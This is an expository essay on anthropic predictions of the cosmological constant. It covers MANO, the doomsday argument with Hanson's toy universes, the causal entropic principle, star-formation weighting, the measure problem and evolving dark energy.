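Starkman and Trotta compare us to a scientist in an isolated New Guinea village a thousand years ago, who sees only jungle beyond her valley and concludes that all people are villagers. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) maintains that we can test whether we are typical by comparing our personal data with those of the world's population, but the villager would have passed the same test by comparing herself with her neighbours.

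This argument weakens the standard calculation less than MANO does, because the calculation covers only what observers like us would find in universes otherwise like ours, but it does limit what the calculation explains. Maor and colleagues also try their formula with a probability of 10⁻⁵ for life like ours, which they take from MANO, but this looks like a mistake. That figure is the probability of a Λ at least as large as ours, whereas their range covers everything within 100 critical densities of zero (the critical density is roughly the average density of our universe). MANO makes a Λ in that range almost certain, though it predicts a value far smaller than ours.

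### The doomsday argument

The choice of class causes the same problem outside cosmology. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, which is an ordinary position if there will ever be a few hundred billion humans, but a very early one if there will be hundreds of trillions. According to the doomsday argument, you should treat yourself as a random draw from all humans and therefore raise your estimate of the chance of early extinction.

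In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, Hanson (1998) tests this with four toy universes. Each has four places and five times, and each of the 20 slots holds a dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. In one universe humans never evolve. In the other three, they die out early, die out later, or become posthumans and spread. The universes are equally probable at first, and you learn that you are a human at time 3. Three universes contain exactly one such human, so without the doomsday argument the chance of early doom is 1/3.

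To apply the argument, divide each universe's probability equally among the members of the reference class that it contains. The result depends on who is a member:

| Reference class | Members if humans die early | Members if they die later | Members if posthumans spread | Chance of early doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and posthumans | 1 | 3 | 7 | 68% |
| Humans only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8 | 6 | 10 | 32% |

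Hanson prints 72% for the first row, but his formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), gives 68%. He finds no satisfactory principle for choosing between the rows. He also suspects that definitions of "creatures like us" are biased when they include everyone at our level or above, much as people tend to define "educated" as having at least their own level of education.

Hanson instead starts from physical states, because intelligence has no special status in physics. Your atoms could have formed a rock, so you might have been in any of the 20 slots of any of the four universes. He gives all 80 possibilities the same probability. Learning that you are a human at time 3 rules out all but three of them, and the chance of early doom is again 1/3.

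He admits two problems with the method. It seems to turn any chance at all of a universe with infinitely many humans into a certainty, and it is hard to use when universes have different numbers of slots. If nobody can solve these problems, he would rather go back to assigning probabilities to whole universes without asking who you might have been. The second problem would arise for Λ, because a universe with a smaller Λ has a larger volume within its horizon. One would have to decide whether to count all of that volume, which is much the same choice as before.

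Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, shows that if we use the widest class, all conscious beings, SSA counts against every theory in proportion to its number of distinguishable observers, and so most favors the theory that you are the only observer. He proposes evaluating physical theories separately for each position you might occupy, and using what you know about your position only to weight these evaluations. The doomsday argument then fails when you apply it to your own species, though it can still work for an outsider who studies us.

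Brewer and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept a mild form of the doomsday argument but claim that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales and wants to estimate the relative sizes of countries. Being born there is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the class. If she widens the class to the world, that share becomes the British share of the world multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, and her birthplace is evidence that both are large. They leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

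Hanson's universes look like a counterexample, because adding monkeys to the class lowers the chance of early doom from 68% to 32%. The choice between two classes makes no difference only if the ratio of their sizes is the same on every hypothesis. Here, including monkeys makes the class eight times as large if humans die early, but less than one and a half times as large if posthumans spread. The ratio of possible observations to galaxies also varies. As Λ falls below the value we observe, the number of galaxies barely changes, while the number of observations that a rare and patient observer could make keeps rising.

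## Do other ways of weighting universes predict the observed value?

Counting galaxies requires a guess about which galaxies can support observers, and counting possible observations requires a guess about how long observers will wait. Bousso, Harnik and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, proposed a weight that needs neither guess. They assume only that observers obey the laws of thermodynamics, so observing uses free energy and produces entropy (roughly, disorder). They therefore weight each universe by the entropy its matter produces within one causally connected region.

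### The causal entropic principle

The region is called a causal diamond. It is defined by two points on the same path through space and time, one just after inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion at the start of our universe, and the other in the far future. The diamond contains every place and time that a signal travelling no faster than light could pass through on its way from the first point to the second.

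Only entropy that matter produces inside the diamond counts. This leaves out the cosmic background radiation, whose entropy was there from the start. Bousso and colleagues also leave out the entropy of black holes and of the cosmic horizon, because they see no connection between that entropy and observers.

Most of the remaining entropy comes from dust warmed by starlight. About a tenth of ordinary matter ends up in stars, and stars burn about a tenth of that. Dust absorbs roughly half of the starlight and re-emits it as infrared, with more than a hundred infrared photons for each visible one. Entropy is roughly proportional to the number of photons, so the dust contributes more entropy than the stars themselves. A universe without heavy elements would have no dust and would get about a hundredth of the weight of ours, even without assuming that life needs heavy elements.

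The prediction for Λ depends on timing. Entropy production peaks 2 to 3.5 billion years after the big bang, and Λ hardly affects this because it is still unimportant then. But Λ does determine when the diamond is widest. In our universe that happens after 3.9 billion years. By our calculation, it would happen after about 1.2 billion years if Λ were ten times larger, and after about 12 billion if it were ten times smaller. The two times match best when Λ is close to the observed value.

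Bousso and colleagues tried two reconstructions of the history of star formation. The median Λ was 4.5 times the observed value with one and 1.7 times with the other, and the observed value was well within the central 68% of both distributions. Counting galaxies did worse in their comparison. The median was nearly a thousand times the observed value if galaxies as small as the smallest known ones can have observers, and 22 times if observers need a galaxy as large as ours.

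### Why very small and very large values both lose

Aaronson explains the result without calculating any entropy. With a flat prior, the probability that Λ lies between ε and 2ε is proportional to ε. A universe with Λ in that range has room for at most about 1/ε observers, with 1/√ε of them in each of 1/√ε periods. Multiplying the probability by the number of observers cancels ε, so every order of magnitude is equally probable and the weighting predicts no particular value. MANO has the same problem at small Λ, which is why Starkman and Trotta needed a minimum value of Λ.

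Stars break the tie because they burn out after some tens of billions of years, however small Λ is. In a universe with a tiny Λ, the number of observers is then roughly proportional to 1/√Λ, and they exist for a fixed length of time. Multiplying by the prior gives a weight proportional to √Λ, which goes to zero as Λ does. If Λ were 2,000 times larger than ours, some galaxies could still form, but they would fly apart before their stars were at their brightest, leaving few in any one causal region.

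Aaronson's 1/√Λ is right for a causal patch, which contains everything that could ever send a signal to the observer. The causal diamond is narrower than the patch at early times. Cline, Frey and Holder (2007) point out in *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe* that the total entropy produced in the diamond approaches a constant as Λ shrinks, so very small values of Λ are even less favored than 1/√Λ implies.

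The main difference from MANO is therefore when observations happen. Starkman and Trotta's observers wait until long after the stars have gone out, whereas Bousso and colleagues count entropy when it is produced, mostly while stars are shining.

### Other parameters, and Hanson's reaction

If Q, the size of the primordial density fluctuations, also varies, the causal entropic principle's prediction changes less than the galaxy weighting's. When Cline and colleagues varied Q by five orders of magnitude, the most probable Λ changed by less than a factor of ten. A larger Q makes galaxies form earlier, but the causal diamond is still narrow then, so they add little entropy.

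They also held Λ fixed and compared our values of three other parameters with the values that get the most weight:

- our Q gets about 1/8 of the maximum weight
- our ratio of ordinary to dark matter gets about 1/2
- our amount of matter per photon gets about 1/8

These are only weights, because Cline and colleagues did not calculate priors for any of the three. A later test using the curvature of space, *Curvature Constraints from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2009), found our universe somewhat disfavoured under some priors but did not rule it out.

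Robin Hanson welcomed the first two papers in *Anthropic Breakthrough*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He called the principle a "simple but powerful solution" to the problem of making anthropic predictions when we know so little about what produces observers. His view conflicts with Starkman and Trotta's conclusion that anthropic predictions of Λ don't work. He also credited the principle with successfully predicting all four parameters, which seems generous given the missing priors.

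Hanson also said he was struggling to understand the principle. On a simple reading, the chance of finding an observer in a small volume of spacetime is proportional to the entropy produced there. But then it is unclear why the principle is stated in terms of large causally connected regions. He wondered whether the idea was that creating observers from scratch requires influences to travel back and forth across the whole region.

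He also noticed that the principle leaves out future observers who might use entropy far more efficiently than we do. He suggested that this might make sense if the aim is only to predict what early observers like us will see. On that reading, the principle and MANO apply to different questions, and the question about early observers is closer to our own situation.

### Does the right entropy count?

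The good fit did not convince Aaronson. There are only a few cosmological parameters to explain, and physicists can invent many anthropic stories, so it isn't very surprising that one fits. He wanted a successful prediction of a parameter nobody had measured yet.

Maor and colleagues had already raised a different objection in 2007, that we have no idea whether all life uses free energy in a way that tracks the entropy produced by stars. In *Replacing Anthropy with entropy*, Maor, Kephart and colleagues (2008) point out that removing all the dust from the solar system would greatly reduce its entropy production but hardly affect life on Earth. They also estimate that matter falling into giant black holes produces about 10⁹⁰ units of entropy a year, compared with a few times 10⁷⁵ from stars, so if life tracks entropy production, we should expect to live near a very large black hole.

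These objections weaken the principle more than its prediction of Λ. Dust multiplies the entropy of starlight by a similar factor in every universe that differs from ours only in Λ, so the factor cancels. The enormous entropy of black holes would cancel in the same way if black holes grew at about the same time as stars formed. Bousso and colleagues say they did, since giant black holes grew fastest a few billion years after the big bang. They expect that including this entropy would make little difference.

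However, they leave it out partly because it seems irrelevant to observers, and the principle was supposed to avoid judgements about what observers need. This judgement would matter much more when comparing universes with different particle physics, where some might produce huge amounts of entropy and no life. Maor, Kephart and colleagues give the example of a universe that goes through several violent changes of state but has too little ordinary matter to make atoms.

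### Counting stars instead of galaxies

A more conventional approach keeps the standard calculation and improves its astrophysics. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, assume that the number of observers is proportional to the mass of stars that ever form. Their model combines the number of dark matter clumps of each size with the rate at which gas inside them turns into stars. This rate depends on how fast cold gas can collapse at early times and how fast hot gas can cool at late times. They applied the model to universes with Λ between zero and 100,000 times the observed value.

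The fraction of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars is highest, at about 27%, when Λ is a tenth of ours, and is 23% in our universe. Anthropic reasoning still doesn't predict our value, because a typical observer would measure a much larger Λ. At a hundred times our Λ, the fraction is about 5%, roughly a fifth of ours, but a flat prior gives a hundred times as many universes per order of magnitude. An observer is therefore about twenty times more likely to find a Λ of that order than one of the order of ours.

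With the flat prior included, the peak moves to about 800 times our Λ. The median is 539 times our Λ, and the probability of a Λ as small as ours is 0.5%. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or other parameters must vary too.

Their 0.5% comes from a model that does not explicitly include the heating of gas by giant black holes, which could stop much of the late star formation in universes with a large Λ. They acknowledge that including it might reduce the discrepancy. They also report that Oh and colleagues, who made the same assumption about observers but used detailed simulations up to 97 billion years, found 12.9% for the same quantity, a factor of 25 higher.

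The choice of prior matters even more. If the energy scale of the vacuum, rather than Λ itself, has a flat prior, the probability rises from 0.5% to 39%. Sorini and colleagues know of no good reason for this prior and refuse to adopt it just because it gives the right answer.

In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018) simulated universes with up to 300 times our Λ using EAGLE, a program that follows gas, stars and black holes as galaxies form. Star formation in our universe peaked 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, before the expansion began to accelerate, so even a tenfold increase in Λ has little effect on star formation. When they compared equal masses of matter, the probability of a Λ as small as ours was about 2%.

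So counting stars makes our Λ surprisingly small, whereas MANO makes it surprisingly large. Better astrophysics has not brought the two any closer.

### Comparing infinities

Part of this disagreement comes from the mathematical problem of comparing infinite numbers of observers. In many theories of the multiverse, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions with every possible Λ, each infinite in size. Every Λ that permits observers then has infinitely many of them, so the ratio of observers at one value to observers at another is undefined.

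For example, the fraction of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which you list them. In the usual order, half are even. If you instead put two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even. Physicists call a rule for making such comparisons a measure, and the lack of an agreed rule is the measure problem.

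The standard calculation already uses a measure, because it weights universes by the number of observers per unit of matter. Bousso and colleagues ask why a universe's efficiency at turning matter into observers should be relevant if it has an infinite supply of both. They add that counting per particle of ordinary matter and counting per photon give different answers when the ratio of particles to photons varies. Their causal diamond avoids both problems by limiting the count to a finite region.

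Barnes and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They applied three measures to the same simulations. The ranges below cover three assumptions about when observers appear after stars form:

| Measure | Median Λ (ours = 1) | Probability of a Λ no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal masses of matter | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% |
| Causal diamond | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73% to 90% |
| Causal patch | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86% to 93% |

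Switching from equal masses to a causal region moves our Λ from the low end of the distribution to the high side. With the causal patch, the probability of a Λ larger than ours is 7% to 14%. This is close to the 5% we found for MANO without its temperature factor, which makes sense because both weights depend on how much matter one observer can reach. MANO's bias toward a small Λ therefore comes partly from counting by region, and the temperature factor explains only why the bias is so extreme.

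Bousso and colleagues argue for counting by region using an idea from black holes. Information that falls into a black hole seems to come out in its radiation, which would create two copies of a quantum state, and quantum mechanics forbids this. The contradiction disappears if physics only has to describe what a single observer can see, since nobody can see both copies. They conjecture that the same idea applies to the whole universe.

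Sorini and colleagues find the motivation for causal measures obscure, because distant galaxies on opposite sides of the sky are out of contact with each other, yet both could have observers. They also think these measures unfairly exclude observers who live early, when the horizon is small. The choice of measure remains an open problem. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), which uses a causal patch to predict the amount of dark matter, still lists it among the main difficulties of anthropic reasoning.

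### What if dark energy changes?

All of these calculations assume that Λ is constant, which recent data give some reason to doubt. In *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, Huang (2026) combined observations of the cosmic background radiation, supernovae, and galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), and found that they disfavour a constant Λ at 2.7σ. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large less than 1% of the time, but physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

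It is also unclear how dark energy would be changing. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, Huang's preferred type of model beats a constant Λ by 3 points, which is weak evidence. A purely descriptive formula beats a constant Λ by 8.2 points. In that formula, dark energy grew denser in the past and is now thinning out, which is hard to explain with ordinary kinds of fields.

A slow change would probably have little effect on counts of galaxies or early stars, which depend mostly on when the expansion started to accelerate. It could greatly change MANO, which depends on the distant future. If dark energy fades, the universe will not settle at the de Sitter temperature we calculate from today's Λ. If the universe eventually collapses, observers who delay their observations will run out of time to make them.

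Huang proposes a universe of the second kind. Its true Λ is negative, but a field of very light hypothetical particles called axions adds enough energy to make the total positive for now. He weights each universe by how long observers could exist in it, regardless of how many there are. This period is typically a few tens of billions of years, so the weight doesn't depend on what happens trillions of years from now. At a random moment in this period, there is about a 40% chance that matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the total energy, as it does today.

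Huang cites Starkman and Trotta for the point that different weights give drastically different predictions, and he does not claim that his own weight is the best. But he calls an anthropic argument unhelpful if its prediction conflicts with the observation that matter and dark energy have similar densities. This test would rule out MANO. It would also make the 40% less impressive, because a weight that failed the test would have been discarded.

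His model also makes a prediction that he did not build in. If matter makes up about 30% of the total, as we observe, dark energy should be thinning out at an accelerating rate, faster than in the simplest models of a slowly changing field. Current data mildly favour this, and better measurements of the expansion could refute it. This comes closer to the kind of test Aaronson asked for.
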